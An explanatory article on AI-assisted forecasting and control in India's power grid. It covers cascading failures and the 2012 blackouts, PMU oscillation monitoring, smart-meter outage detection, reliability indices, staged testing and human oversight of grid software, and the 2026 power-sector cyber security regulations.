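The ministers want the grid to forecast outages, Hindustan Times reported. This combines two different problems, because worn-out equipment causes only some outages. A healthy line can also trip when it carries too much power, and a discom can switch off a village when it runs short of supply.

In a grid-wide disturbance, one failure overloads other equipment and can black out several states within seconds. Load despatch centres have to prevent these disturbances, with very few past blackouts to learn from. A local fault, such as a branch on a wire, cuts off a street or a village. Discoms have plenty of examples of such faults because they repair them every day.

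### How one failure spreads

Suppose three identical lines each carry 300 MW into a city, and protective equipment disconnects any line that carries more than 400 MW. If lightning disables one line, the other two have to carry 450 MW each. The equipment disconnects one of them, and then the last line, which now has to carry all 900 MW. The city loses its whole supply although only one line had a fault, which engineers call a cascading failure. If the three lines had been carrying 250 MW each, the remaining two would have carried 375 MW each and nobody would have lost power.

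Grid planners try to prevent cascades with the N-1 rule, the same test used in security-constrained dispatch. It requires the grid to keep working with any one of its N elements missing. In the example, the three lines may carry at most 800 MW between them. India's rule covers voltage and frequency as well as loading, according to Power Line's *Streamlining the System* (2022). The Central Electricity Authority's *Manual on Transmission Planning Criteria* (2023) accepts that planners might not design the grid for rare, extreme events, and calls for defence schemes to deal with them, such as relays that automatically disconnect some customers when the frequency falls.

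The safe limit changes whenever a line is out of service. With one of the three lines down for maintenance, the limit drops from 800 MW to 400 MW. Operators who keep sending 750 MW will see nothing wrong, but a single fault could cause a blackout.

### The blackouts of July 2012

At 2:33 am on 30 July 2012, northern India's grid collapsed while supplying about 36,000 MW. Operators restored it by 4 pm, but at 1 pm the next day the northern, eastern and north-eastern grids collapsed together, with a load of about 48,000 MW. The Enquiry Committee (2012), which the power ministry set up under the CEA's chairperson, reconstructed both events using data from recorders at substations and control rooms.

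Before the first collapse, the north was importing about 5,700 MW, most of it from the west. On 28 July, POWERGRID had shut down one circuit of the main route, from Bina through Gwalior to Agra, for an upgrade. Faults had put other lines out of service, and operators had opened others to keep the voltage down. That left one 400 kV circuit as the only strong link. Its Bina–Gwalior stretch was carrying about 1,450 MW, within the wires' heat limit.

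A distance relay disconnected the line anyway. This type of relay estimates impedance, the voltage divided by the current, because a short circuit makes the voltage fall and the current rise. A heavy load has the same effect to a lesser degree. Leaving aside reactive power, the impedance in ohms is

impedance = (voltage in kV)² / power in MW

At 400 kV and 700 MW, the line's apparent impedance is 229 ohms. Just before the trip, the line was at 374 kV and 1,450 MW, which gives 96 ohms. That seems to have been low enough to trigger the relay's backup setting, which is meant for faults on more distant lines. The recorders showed no fault.

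Losing the line would have been harmless if another route could have carried the power. The power flowing between two parts of an alternating-current grid is approximately

P = V₁V₂ sin δ / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the reactance of the path (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the angle by which one end's voltage wave leads the other's. Suppose δ is 30°, so that sin δ is 0.5. If losing the short route doubles X, δ has to reach 90° to carry the same power. Sin δ can't exceed 1, so if X more than doubles, no angle is large enough. Generators on the exporting side then speed up, those on the importing side slow down, and the two groups fall out of step.

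In 2012 power had to take a very long detour from the west to the north through the eastern grid. As the two groups of generators fell out of step, relays opened one link after another. Within 3.6 seconds of the first trip, the north was isolated and about 5,800 MW short. Automatic relays should have been able to disconnect up to 10,000 MW of load to stop the fall in frequency, but they disconnected far too little.

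The second collapse began on the same route, with many of the same lines still out. At about 12:50 pm a 250 MW generating unit at Suratgarh in Rajasthan tripped. The flow on each of two smaller lines from the west rose from just over 100 MW to nearly 300 MW, and both tripped. The Bina–Gwalior line followed at 13:00:13. The west separated from the other three regions about seven seconds later, and their frequency settled near 48.1 Hz for about a minute before the final collapse. Those regions had lost about 3,000 MW of imports and had relays designed to disconnect more than 11,000 MW of load. The committee thought working governors might have been enough to save them.

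### When a warning could have helped

| Time | Event | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July, 11:47 | POWERGRID takes one Bina–Gwalior–Agra circuit out of service | POWERGRID and the despatch centres, by moving the work or lowering the transfer limit |
| 29 July, 15:10 | Heavy flows cause a near miss | The despatch centres, and states drawing more than their schedules |
| 30 July, before 2:33 | More lines trip, and the northern centre tells states to cut demand | State despatch centres and discoms |
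| 2:33:11.9 | The Bina–Gwalior line trips | Nobody, because only automatic equipment is fast enough |
| 2:33:15.5 | The north separates from the rest of the grid | Nobody, because survival depends on governors and load-shedding relays |

The near miss came more than 11 hours before the first blackout. The national auditor, CAG (2014), mentions it, and Firstpost's *Northern grid almost failed a day before collapse* (2012) gives the time.

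Operators already knew that the line was too heavily loaded. The northern despatch centre had told its states to reduce demand, and the western centre had told its states to reduce generation. The Enquiry Committee concluded from recorded telephone calls that regional staff had made "desperate efforts", but the flow on the line hardly changed. A more accurate forecast would have made little difference unless the states had also followed instructions.

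Software could still have helped with two problems. The national centre did not lower the transfer limit after unplanned line outages, partly because the calculation needed specialists and operators could not do it in real time. Operators also could not readily tell whether a heavy load would trip a relay. Engineers can work out both answers from network data and relay settings without machine learning, although a trained model could help them check more cases. With earlier answers, operators could have rerouted power over direct-current links, called on hydro plants or disconnected some customers.

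Cutting off some customers because of a warning can be right even when a blackout is unlikely. If disconnecting 1,000 MW would prevent a collapse that disconnects 36,000 MW for the same length of time, the cut is worthwhile when the chance of collapse is above 1,000/36,000, or about 3 per cent. An operator who waits until a collapse is more likely than not will usually act too late.

### Readings every 40 milliseconds

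The angle δ is the best single measure of the strain between two parts of a grid, and phasor measurement units (PMUs) let operators track it. Each unit reports the size and angle of the voltage wave with a precise time stamp, so a control room can compare stations hundreds of kilometres apart. In July 2012 the north had nine units and the west three, while the east and north-east had none. The western units' clocks appeared to be out of sync, and the units at Agra and Vindhyachal supplied no data. India now has around 1,700 units, according to *Locating Control-Induced and Electromechanical Oscillations in a Modern Power System* (Katariya, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IIT Kharagpur and Grid India.

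A reading every 40 milliseconds is 25 readings a second. When something disturbs the grid, generators in different regions swing against each other like weights joined by springs, often about once every two seconds. For an oscillation of 0.5 Hz,

25 readings per second ÷ 0.5 cycles per second = 50 readings per cycle

This is more than enough to trace the shape of each swing. Ordinary telemetry that arrives every four seconds would measure the same oscillation once every two cycles, always at the same point, so it would show a flat line.

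Faster oscillations are harder to measure. In Power Peak Digest's *Grid stability concerns intensify at major ISTS renewable hubs* (2026), Grid India describes daily oscillations in several frequency bands at large solar and wind sites.

| Oscillation | Frequency | Readings per cycle at 25 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage swings linked to slow plant controllers | 0.1–0.2 Hz | 125–250 |
| Swing between regions, 24 September 2025 | 0.45 Hz | 56 |
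| Swings linked to voltage-control equipment | 3.5–7 Hz | 4–7 |
| Swings where the connection to the grid is weak | 8–20 Hz | 1–3 |

Software needs more than two readings per cycle to identify an oscillation's frequency. At 25 readings a second, a 20 Hz oscillation can look like one of 5 Hz, so an engineer might blame the wrong equipment. To catch these fast oscillations, control rooms need more frequent readings from the affected sites.

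PMUs also provide a check on what people report. On 24 September 2025, Tamil Nadu told the southern control room by phone that it had lost 600 MW of generation. PMU data showed that the loss was about 2,500 MW, much of it from solar and wind plants that had failed to stay connected during a voltage dip.

### How software flags a growing oscillation

Most oscillations die away. The damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly:

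size after n cycles ≈ starting size × e^(−2πζn)

| Damping ratio | Size after one cycle | Size after ten cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 73 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 94 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 0 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| −1.5 per cent | 110 per cent | 257 per cent |

With a damping ratio of −1.5 per cent, a 20 MW swing at 0.5 Hz would grow to 100 MW in about 34 seconds. An automatic scheme could respond in that time, but an operator would hardly have time to work out the cause. Low but positive damping is a more useful warning, because operators can reduce flows between regions before a disturbance sets off a large swing.

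To estimate damping, software finds the combination of growing or shrinking waves that best fits the latest 10 or 20 seconds of readings. It then moves forward a second and repeats the calculation. Katariya and colleagues used a version called the matrix pencil method and found damping of about 5 per cent in the 0.45 Hz swing after Tamil Nadu's loss. *Situational Awareness in Indian Power Grid using Synchrophasor Data*, published in 2024, proposes another algorithm for slow oscillations.

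An alarm should depend on an oscillation's size as well as its damping. A tiny oscillation with poor damping may be noise, and a large one with good damping will end in seconds. Slides from the equipment supplier GE Vernova, published by NASPI (2026), describe software with separate alarms for damping and size in each frequency band, which is a sensible design.

Some oscillations continue because a piece of equipment keeps driving them. On 17 May 2025, a 3.81 Hz oscillation spread from northern solar plants as far as the north-east. The grid operator attributed it to communication delays in the plants' voltage controls. One cycle at that frequency lasts 262 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond delay puts a correction more than a third of a cycle behind. By then the voltage may already have recovered, so the correction can push it too far. The researchers could not confirm the cause directly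 because they had no access to the manufacturers' control settings.

Operators have to find the source of such an oscillation to stop it. Katariya and colleagues calculated which way the oscillation's energy was flowing along each line and followed it back. They traced a similar event that September to northern solar areas, and operators ended the oscillation by changing the mode of a device that steadies the voltage. The method can only trace a source within the area the data cover. After the loss in Tamil Nadu, an analysis of north-eastern readings identified a point in the north-east as the source, although the original failure was at the other end of the country.

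These calculations don't require software that learns from past events. Machine learning might help identify an oscillation's type, or locate its source when some readings are missing. The northern regional centre has proposed research on this, in which engineers would train models on recorded and simulated oscillations (NRLDC, 2025).

### Grid India's plan and what has followed

At an energy conference on 17 September 2025, Grid India's head, Saxena, described a wider use of AI. According to Down To Earth's *India to deploy AI for real-time grid risk detection* (2025), software would analyse live data at 40-millisecond resolution to find weak points and abnormal patterns across the grid. It would then alert control rooms or trigger corrective action automatically. Grid India would start at the national centre and gradually extend the system to regional and state control rooms.

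The plan is supposed to reduce response times from minutes to seconds. In July 2012, even a few seconds would have been too slow once the Bina–Gwalior line had tripped. The software would be more valuable if it detected stress on the grid before a line tripped, for example by detecting an unusually wide phase angle between the western and northern grids for the time of day.

The clearest progress since the speech is an order for more sensors. In April 2026 the National Committee on Transmission assigned POWERGRID the second phase of India's PMU programme, according to T&D India's *PGCIL to implement Phase II of URTDSM project under RTM* (2026). POWERGRID is to install around 1,087 more units within 36 months, or by about spring 2029, for about ₹1,133 crore, including seven years of maintenance. The project includes AI software for "identified analytical applications", but engineers will settle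 the details later. Control rooms already use the existing units to calculate oscillation frequencies and damping, and they have detected more than 100 oscillation events.

Operators may detect an oscillation but be unable to stop it. On 22 and 23 February 2026, a planned line outage greatly weakened the Bikaner-II substation's connection to the grid in Rajasthan. Power Peak Digest reports that oscillations of around 20 Hz persisted while operators disconnected some solar and wind plants and switched other equipment on and off. The oscillations ended only after at least one circuit returned to service. Grid India wants machines and inverters that strengthen the grid at such sites. Software could have helped by calculating before the outage how weak the connection would become.

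A larger failure followed at Khavda in Gujarat, the world's largest renewable energy complex. On 13 May 2026 the grid lost 8,963 MW of renewable power in 16 seconds, and 17 high-capacity lines tripped. *Inside the Khavda power grid scare* (Singh, 2026) reports an expert committee's finding that a line between Indore and Asoj had tripped, the voltage had begun to fluctuate, and the inverters at Khavda had responded badly. The national frequency fell to 49.39 Hz, which triggered load-shedding relays in several regions.

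The trouble at Khavda, like the 2012 blackout, began with the loss of one line, but this time the grid as a whole survived. A program that checked only for overloaded lines would probably not have detected the danger, which came from how thousands of inverters reacted to a voltage dip. Engineers can look for such weaknesses by testing inverters and simulating faults before a site reaches full output.

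The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also had warning signs. The grid oscillated during two periods in the half hour before it, according to S&P Global's *Spain blackout probe to focus on reasons for overvoltage* (2025). But the final report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, lists oscillations as one of many causes, along with poor voltage control and plants that disconnected. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that events had gone far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. An oscillation alarm would have warned operators, but they would also have needed enough equipment to hold the voltage down. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain and Portugal had too few PMUs for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

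### Why blackouts are hard to learn from

The July 2012 blackouts give an outage model only two examples to learn from, and the second largely repeated the first. A demand model, by comparison, gets a new example every 15 minutes. The grid has also changed since 2012. The southern region joined the other four in one synchronised system in December 2013, and solar power now makes up a much larger share of supply.

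Near misses provide more examples. Das reported 68 major disturbances at renewable sites, or about 1.6 a month. A model can learn from these which conditions lead to a large loss of generation, but not which losses would black out a region. The records also need to show what operators did, because if operators reduce a dangerous flow and nothing happens, the model may learn that the flow was safe.

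Engineers can also simulate thousands of failures and train a model on the results. The simulator has to allow for equipment and people that fail to act as they should. A simulation of the 30 July 2012 blackout that assumed the load-shedding relays worked as designed might have shown the northern grid surviving, since the relays could in theory have disconnected far more than the 5,800 MW the grid had lost.

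Another approach is to train software on normal operation and have it flag anything unusual. This needs no examples of blackouts, but it may also flag harmless changes, such as a new power line or a national holiday. As with transformer alarms, most warnings of a rare event will be false. A program that checks the grid every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would interrupt operators about nine times a day.

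Calculating whether the grid could survive each likely failure seems a better basis for warnings than using a model trained to predict blackouts directly. Operators can also use the calculation to identify which line or plant is the problem.

### Detecting a local outage

A discom without smart meters often learns of a local outage when customers phone. A suitably equipped smart meter can report it within seconds. When the supply fails, a small store of energy keeps the meter's radio working long enough to send a message known as a last gasp. The meter sends another message when the supply returns. Some messages get lost because many meters transmit at once and the equipment that relays them may have lost power too.

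Outage software compares the messages with a map of the network and looks for a single failed device that would explain them all.

| Homes without supply | Likely cause | Where the crew should start |
|---|---|---|
| One home, with its neighbours still supplied | The wire to the home, its own wiring or the meter | The home |
| Nearly all homes on one transformer | The transformer or its fuse | The transformer |
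| Homes on several transformers along one branch | A broken wire or blown fuse further up the branch | The start of the branch |
| Every home on the feeder | A fault that opened the feeder's circuit breaker | The substation, then along the line |

The discom should first remove from its data any outages it caused itself, such as when it cuts off a prepaid customer who has run out of credit or switches off a feeder because of a shortage. Software that can't tell these deliberate cuts from faults would send crews to look for broken wires on undamaged feeders. Shortage cuts were a serious problem in 2026. Official figures cited in *A power warning India needs to heed* (Anand, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) put the evening shortfall between 1 April and 20 September at more than four times the previous year's.

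Outage detection can work before every home has a smart meter. Suppose only 10 of the 50 homes on a transformer have one, and each last-gasp message has a 70 per cent chance of arriving. If messages are lost independently of one another, at least three will arrive in 99.8 per cent of outages. Three from the same transformer are good evidence of a fault there, provided the discom's records list those homes under the right transformer.

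A missing meter reading is weaker evidence of an outage than a last-gasp message. If a radio relay breaks down, 200 meters may stop reporting while every home still has power. The software can check other meters nearby, or the transformer's own meter if it has one, before the utility sends a crew.

The CEA's digitalisation framework for discoms includes "predictive fault location", Business Standard reports. This usually means locating a fault that has already happened, despite the name. Equipment at the substation can estimate the impedance between itself and the fault. If that is 2 ohms and the line has 0.4 ohms per kilometre, the fault is about 5 km away. A branching feeder may have several points at that distance, and the meters that have lost supply show which branch to search.

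### Forecasting local faults

Detecting an outage helps a discom restore power sooner, while forecasting one gives it a chance to prevent the outage or prepare. Naik promised both detection and forecasting at the conclave, The Tribune reported. Besides transformer failures, the most promising outages to forecast are those caused by storms and overloads, because a discom can get useful warning of both.

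To predict storm outages, engineers divide the discom's area into districts and collect data on past faults in each, along with the wind, rain, tree cover and age of the poles. A model then uses the weather forecast to estimate how many faults each district will have. It can't predict which branch will fall on which wire, but the district estimates are enough for the discom to decide where its crews should wait.

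Suppose the model predicts 30 faults in a coastal district and 10 in an inland one, and the discom has eight crews. Splitting the crews evenly would give each coastal crew an average of 7.5 faults to repair and each inland crew 2.5. Sending six to the coast and two inland would give every crew five. If the storm's path is uncertain, the discom can keep two crews at a depot between the districts until the forecast improves.

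A discom can check such a model after each storm by comparing predicted and actual faults in every district. It should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as sending crews in proportion to the faults in the last similar storm. A discom that sees only one or two severe storms a year will need records from other utilities, or many years of its own, to train the model properly.

Overload forecasts compare a transformer's expected load with its capacity. If a 100 kVA transformer carries 90 kVA on a 36°C evening and its load rises by 4 kVA per degree, a forecast of 41°C for the next evening implies a load of 110 kVA. The discom has a day to move some homes to another transformer or ask a large customer to use less. If it can do neither, it can place a crew with spare fuses nearby. Simple regression may be accurate enough for this forecast.

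Shortages are a third cause of lost supply, and the demand and generation forecasts that control rooms already make are the right tools for predicting them. Better public records would also help. Anand and colleagues found little reliable public data on true shortages, so they used Google searches for 49 power-cut terms in 12 languages as a rough substitute. Searches peaked during the May heatwave and rose again in early September. Villages had much longer cuts than cities, but people in places with poor internet access may search less, so the method could understate the difference.

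### Measuring reliability

Utilities around the world measure outages with two standard indices. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions the average customer has in a year. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the average customer's total time without supply.

SAIFI = total customer interruptions / customers served

SAIDI = total customer-minutes without supply / customers served

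Suppose a discom with 10,000 customers has three outages in a year. A feeder fault cuts off 2,000 customers for one hour, a storm cuts off 1,000 for five hours, and a failed transformer cuts off 50 for ten hours. That makes 3,050 customer interruptions and 450,000 customer-minutes, so SAIFI is 0.305 and SAIDI is 45 minutes. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives the average length of an interruption, about 148 minutes. Preventing an outage lowers both indices, but repairing a fault faster usually lowers only SAIDI.

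| Change | SAIFI | SAIDI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 45.0 minutes |
| Meters let crews start 15 minutes sooner in every outage | 0.305 | 40.4 minutes |
| A prediction prevents the transformer failure | 0.300 | 42.0 minutes |
| Crews placed in advance shorten the storm outage to 200 minutes | 0.305 | 35.0 minutes |

Detecting outages faster cannot reduce SAIFI, because customers have already lost supply by then. A vendor that claims to predict and prevent outages should therefore be able to show a lower SAIFI. Badly served streets are also hard to see in the averages. The 50 homes that went without power for ten hours add only three minutes to SAIDI, so a discom should also publish how many customers had more than, say, ten outages or 24 hours without supply.

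Smart meters can make reliability look worse when it has not changed. If the discom used to time each outage from the first phone call, 15 minutes after the outage began, its old records would show a SAIDI of 40.4 minutes. Once meters record the true starting time, the figure would rise 11 per cent to 45 minutes. The increase would be larger if the old records had missed some outages. A fair comparison uses the same instruments before and after smart meters are installed, such as feeder meters that were already in place.

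The comparison also needs consistent rules about which outages count. Utilities often exclude very short interruptions, and sometimes those caused by exceptional storms. A discom could also improve its figures by classifying more outages as load-shedding and excluding them. The CEA's framework aims to reduce the frequency and duration of outages, but according to Business Standard, its only numerical target is for energy losses. Adding targets for SAIFI and SAIDI, with fixed definitions, would give discoms a reason to use their meter data for more than billing.

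Poddar, who heads the vendor WorkOnGrid, claims in the headline of his article that "AI-first" smart-meter centres cut outage times. This is plausible because the "last-gasp" message a meter sends when it loses power can arrive well before a customer's phone call, but a discom should ask how many minutes the system saved and how the vendor measured them.

The eastern discom in Andhra Pradesh, which already uses smart-meter data to manage outages, would be a good place to measure the effect. It could compare, over at least one full monsoon, feeders where it uses the data with similar feeders where it doesn't. If outages become shorter but no less frequent, the system is detecting faults well but preventing few of them.

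## Testing, human control and cyber security

At the October conclave, Joshi asked for data governance, cyber security, skilled staff and rigorous testing as conditions for using AI on the grid, and said human oversight and accountability "must remain central" to critical operations, Hindustan Times reported. Khattar asked for skilled staff, data security and "responsible AI". As reported, neither speaker specified what result a tool needs to pass a test or who would carry out the testing, so for now each utility must decide when a tool is good enough. Engineers usually let new software do a little more only after it has performed well with less.

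### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What the tool may do | What to measure | When to stop | How to fall back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on past data | Make predictions for days that have already happened | Error against the present method, above all on the worst days | It does no better than the present method | Nothing to undo |
| Shadow running | Make live predictions that operators don't act on | Live error, late answers, missing data | Live results are clearly worse than in the trial | Switch the tool off |
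| Advice | Recommend actions that operators may reject | How much of the bad advice operators catch | Operators accept bad advice or ignore the tool | Return to the previous method |
| Automatic action | Act within fixed limits | Attempts to exceed a limit, time needed to regain manual control | It exceeds a limit or loses reliable data | Move to a safe setting chosen in advance |

The utility should write down the pass mark before the trial on past data and withhold some of the data from the vendor. Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of a forecast, none better than the present one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking better by luck. If the versions' results are unrelated, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A utility that withholds last summer's data, and tests only the vendor's final choice on it, is much less likely to buy a version that looked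 better only by luck.

Live data is messier than archived data. If a tool needs readings from 40 substations and each arrives on time 99 per cent of the time, the tool has to cope with at least one missing reading about 33 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Maharashtra's dispatch pilot in 2025 was a shadow run, meaning its schedules never controlled a plant. Demand and solar forecasts need about a year of shadow running to cover a summer, a monsoon and the main festivals.

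The rate at which operators accept an AI tool's recommendations is almost useless for judging whether they can spot the wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and operators reject 60. If they understand the tool, the 60 might include 40 of the wrong ones. If they reject at random, the 60 will include about three. The acceptance rate is 94 per cent in both cases. Someone has to review the recommendations, including a sample of those that operators accepted, to determine which were right.

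When a tool acts automatically, a separate, simpler program should enforce its limits, because a fault in the tool could also disable limits built into it. The safe response to a loss of data depends on the equipment being controlled. If a battery is supplying 100 MW, stopping it at once would take that power from the grid, while reducing its output over ten minutes gives operators time to replace that power. Switches are usually safest left where they are while the software calls the operator.

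Manual operation is a fallback only if operators can still do the work. A control room could have them prepare schedules by hand for one shift a month, in parallel with the software, and record how long it takes to switch to manual scheduling. If the switch takes 40 minutes, a failure at 6 pm could leave operators without a fresh schedule for nearly three time blocks as evening demand rises.

### A wrong forecast and a wrong switching command

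A discom's demand forecast can be wrong many times a day without much harm, because reserves cover the difference and the next forecast can correct for it. But a switching command takes effect immediately. If software energises a line while a crew is working on it, someone may die. If it opens the wrong line, the power moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

A success rate excellent for a forecast can be unacceptable for switching. A forecast that is good enough 99.9 per cent of the time fails in about 35 time blocks a year. A controller that performs ten switching operations a day with the same success rate gets three or four wrong a year.

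Live trials can't show that such a controller is safe enough. After n operations without a mistake, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. A perfect year of 3,650 operations is therefore consistent with three mistakes in the next year. It would take 30 perfect years to show with the same confidence that the software makes fewer than one mistake in ten years. A simulator can run more trials, but only of situations its designers thought to include.

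The protection has to come from outside the software. Before touching a line, crews disconnect it, earth it and padlock the switches, which software can't unlock. Interlocks, devices that block unsafe combinations of switches, work the same way whether a person or a program sends the command. A conventional power-flow calculation can check each proposed action for overloads. Even with all three, a discom should probably limit automatic switching to restoring supply after faults, where it shortens outages, and have the software only recommend other switching.

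### Human control when seconds count

| Time available | Example | What people can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Choosing which plants to run tomorrow | Each decision |
| Minutes | Relieving an overloaded line | Each action, after a quick check |
| Seconds or less | Disconnecting customers as frequency collapses | The rules, in advance |

In July 2012 northern India separated from the rest of the grid 3.6 seconds after the first line tripped, too quickly for an operator to read and approve a response. Governors and load-shedding relays already act at this speed without approval. Engineers control them by choosing their settings, testing them and reviewing their actions afterwards, and AI that acts within seconds needs to be controlled the same way. Grid India's 40-millisecond monitoring plan includes automatic corrective action, so "human in the loop" can't mean that a person approves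 every step.

For slower decisions, operators need information they can check. For example, the screen could show that line 9 is at 108 per cent of its limit, that opening line 14 would bring it down to 93 per cent, and that no other line would exceed 95 per cent. This is more useful than "Open line 14, confidence 92 per cent", which gives operators almost nothing to check. The screen should also show how old the readings are and what will probably happen if nobody acts.

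Operators also need the authority to reject the software's advice, which in India depends partly on where they work. A state must follow its regional despatch centre's instruction first and dispute it later. If software at the regional centre recommends a cut in demand and the operator there passes it on, distrust of the software doesn't entitle staff in the state to refuse. The regional operator is the last person who can reject the advice, and should have written permission to do so without a penalty. The centre should record the advice, the data behind it, the software version and the operator's decision. Otherwise investigators will find it hard to tell a software fault from a human mistake, and the operator on duty may be blamed for both.

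### When operators trust the software too much

People who work with automated advice often stop checking it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students worked in a simulated cockpit where the ordinary instruments were always right. Students who also had an automated aid responded to 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, while those without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events.

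Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from AI, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

Neither experiment involved grid operators, but something similar happened in an American control room on 14 August 2003, when the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed without warning. According to the joint US-Canadian inquiry, operators assumed for more than an hour that the lack of alarms meant the grid was fine, and they discounted phone calls from outside that suggested otherwise. About two hours after the software failed, a cascade of line failures cut off power to around 50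 million people.

A "heartbeat" signal, which stops when the software does, would have exposed that fault. Bad advice is harder to guard against, but operators can record their own estimate before they see the software's, and instructors can slip wrong advice into simulator exercises and count how often trainees catch it. Saxena of Grid India named over-reliance as a risk in September 2025 and described plans to train operators in data science, AI ethics and "algorithmic risk management", according to Down To Earth. That training should put practice in catching wrong advice before lectures on ethics.

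### The AI assurance framework

In the same speech, Saxena said the government was preparing a national AI assurance framework for critical infrastructure. It would require AI models that people can explain, human oversight, and clear rules on when to refer a decision upwards. It would draw on the EU's AI Act and on work by NIST, the US standards institute.

The government does not appear to have published this framework by early December 2026. The power sector's own guidance is also unfinished. *Making AI work for India’s electricity consumers and workers*, a November newspaper article by Bhatiani and Chowdhary, reports that the CEA has set up a committee to recommend guidelines for adopting AI. A utility buying a tool today should therefore not accept "compliant with the national framework" as a selling point.

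The electronics and IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are based on seven principles and cover risk, accountability and institutions, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute. The guidelines are voluntary and apply to every industry, so they don't set limits specific to the grid, such as how many overloads an AI system at a despatch centre may miss.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, which roughly means that it directly protects equipment or people. Software that disconnects an overloaded transformer would probably qualify, but an ordinary demand forecast probably would not. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, and design the systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. The Act also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on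 automated output.

European rules are weaker in practice than this list suggests. Makers of AI for electricity assess their own compliance, without an outside body. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. An Indian buyer should still ask for the maker's test records, because a European declaration of compliance would be the maker's own statement.

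India is also developing guidelines for reporting AI failures in critical infrastructure, including power, with a central database of incidents, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. This would fill a gap, because a utility may not have to report a tool's dangerous advice as a cyber incident if the cause was a design error rather than an attack. Other utilities with the same tool would then have no warning.

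### The 2026 cyber security regulations

The CEA's Cyber Security in Power Sector Regulations, 2026, set binding rules for utilities. They appeared in the official gazette on 31 July 2026 and take effect on 1 April 2027, according to SolarQuarter's *CEA Cyber Security Regulations 2026 Set New Power Sector Protection Standards* (2026). Legal 500's *Cybersecurity Is Now A Contract Risk* (2026) gives that date for "most" of the provisions, so some clauses that concern suppliers may take effect on a different date.

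The regulations cover organisations that run operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, along with any office systems connected to it. Generating companies, companies with their own power plants and storage owners come under the rules from 50 MW upwards. The regulations only encourage smaller ones to adopt basic protections. KPMG's *What the CEA's 2026 cyber security regulations mean for the power sector* (2026) defends the threshold as a way to focus on the plants that matter most to the grid. But if fifty 40 MW solar plants all use the same control software, a single flaw could affect 2,000 MW outside the rules, as much capacity as a large coal station.

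Several of the rules determine how a utility can install AI.

| Rule | What it means for an AI tool |
|---|---|
| OT networks are physically separate from the internet and office networks | An outside forecasting service can't send commands straight to equipment |
| Data that has to cross between networks goes through one-way gateways | Readings can flow out to the tool, but its results need another approved route back |
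| Remote access to critical assets is for emergency troubleshooting only | A supplier can't log in every week to retrain software there |
| Operating data, cloud copies and backups stay in India | A cloud-based tool needs servers in India |
| Suppliers provide digitally signed updates and a list of components | Staff can check what is in a new version and who made it before installing it |

SolarQuarter and Dey (2026), in *CEA Notifies Cybersecurity Norms for Power Plants, ESS of Over 50 MW*, both describe the separation as mandatory. Indian Infrastructure's *CEA notifies CEA (Cyber Security in Power Sector) Regulations, 2026* (2026) says operational technology (OT) must "generally" be isolated, which suggests some exceptions. A utility planning automatic control should ask the CEA whether exceptions apply before it designs the system. Forecasting is easier because the tool can run on the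 office side and an operator can enter the result.

Each organisation must appoint a senior employee as chief information security officer for at least three years, reporting to the head of the organisation. It must also have a security team in India working around the clock, a crisis plan, a register of its equipment and software, an annual audit, and certification to the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 or an equivalent. The same firm may not do the audit for more than two years in a row.

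Organisations must report cyber incidents to CSIRT-Power, the sector's response team, within six hours. Sabotage of critical systems is more serious, but they have 24 hours to report it. Dey describes this longer deadline as applying to confirmed sabotage, and confirmation takes time. A utility that only suspects sabotage should assume that the six-hour deadline applies.

GetMarks' *Central Electricity Authority Notifies Cybersecurity Regulations for Power Sector*, a summary for exam candidates, adds that new critical systems need security testing before they go into use, and that utilities have one month to fix serious flaws and three months to fix lesser ones. If those deadlines are right, utilities will need a quick way to retest AI tools, since an update that closes a security hole can also change a tool's forecasts. Engineers could compare the old and new versions in an afternoon by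 running both on a standard set of past days, including the worst ones.

Draft rules on connecting to the grid may also give the CEA a stronger penalty. It could have users disconnected until they comply with the technical standards, which include its cyber security rules, according to Mondaq's *CEA Issues Draft Central Electricity Authority (Technical Standards For Connectivity)*. The threat is credible against a solar plant but much less so against a discom, because disconnecting a discom would black out its customers.

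### Risks that AI adds

False data can cause AI tools to make errors even if nobody tampers with the software. The cause may be a broken sensor, a clerical error or an attack. Engineers can detect much of the false data with physical checks, because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it plus small losses. They should also keep earlier versions of the software and its training data, so they can restore them if a new version has been trained on bad readings.

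Suppliers are another risk because they often have to update their tools, and someone who breaks into a supplier's systems might reach many utilities through one update. If updates are signed, a utility can check that a file came from the supplier and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the supplier's own systems had not been compromised. The utility should therefore try each update on a test system first.

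The number of connected devices is growing too, and discoms can switch off many of their smart meters remotely. If a faulty program disconnected 10 lakh homes at once, each using 1 kilowatt, the grid would suddenly have 1 GW too much supply. A separate limit on how many homes the system may disconnect per hour would reduce the impact, whatever the cause. The Daily Jagran says utilities have to protect everything from the meter through the communication network to the billing system.

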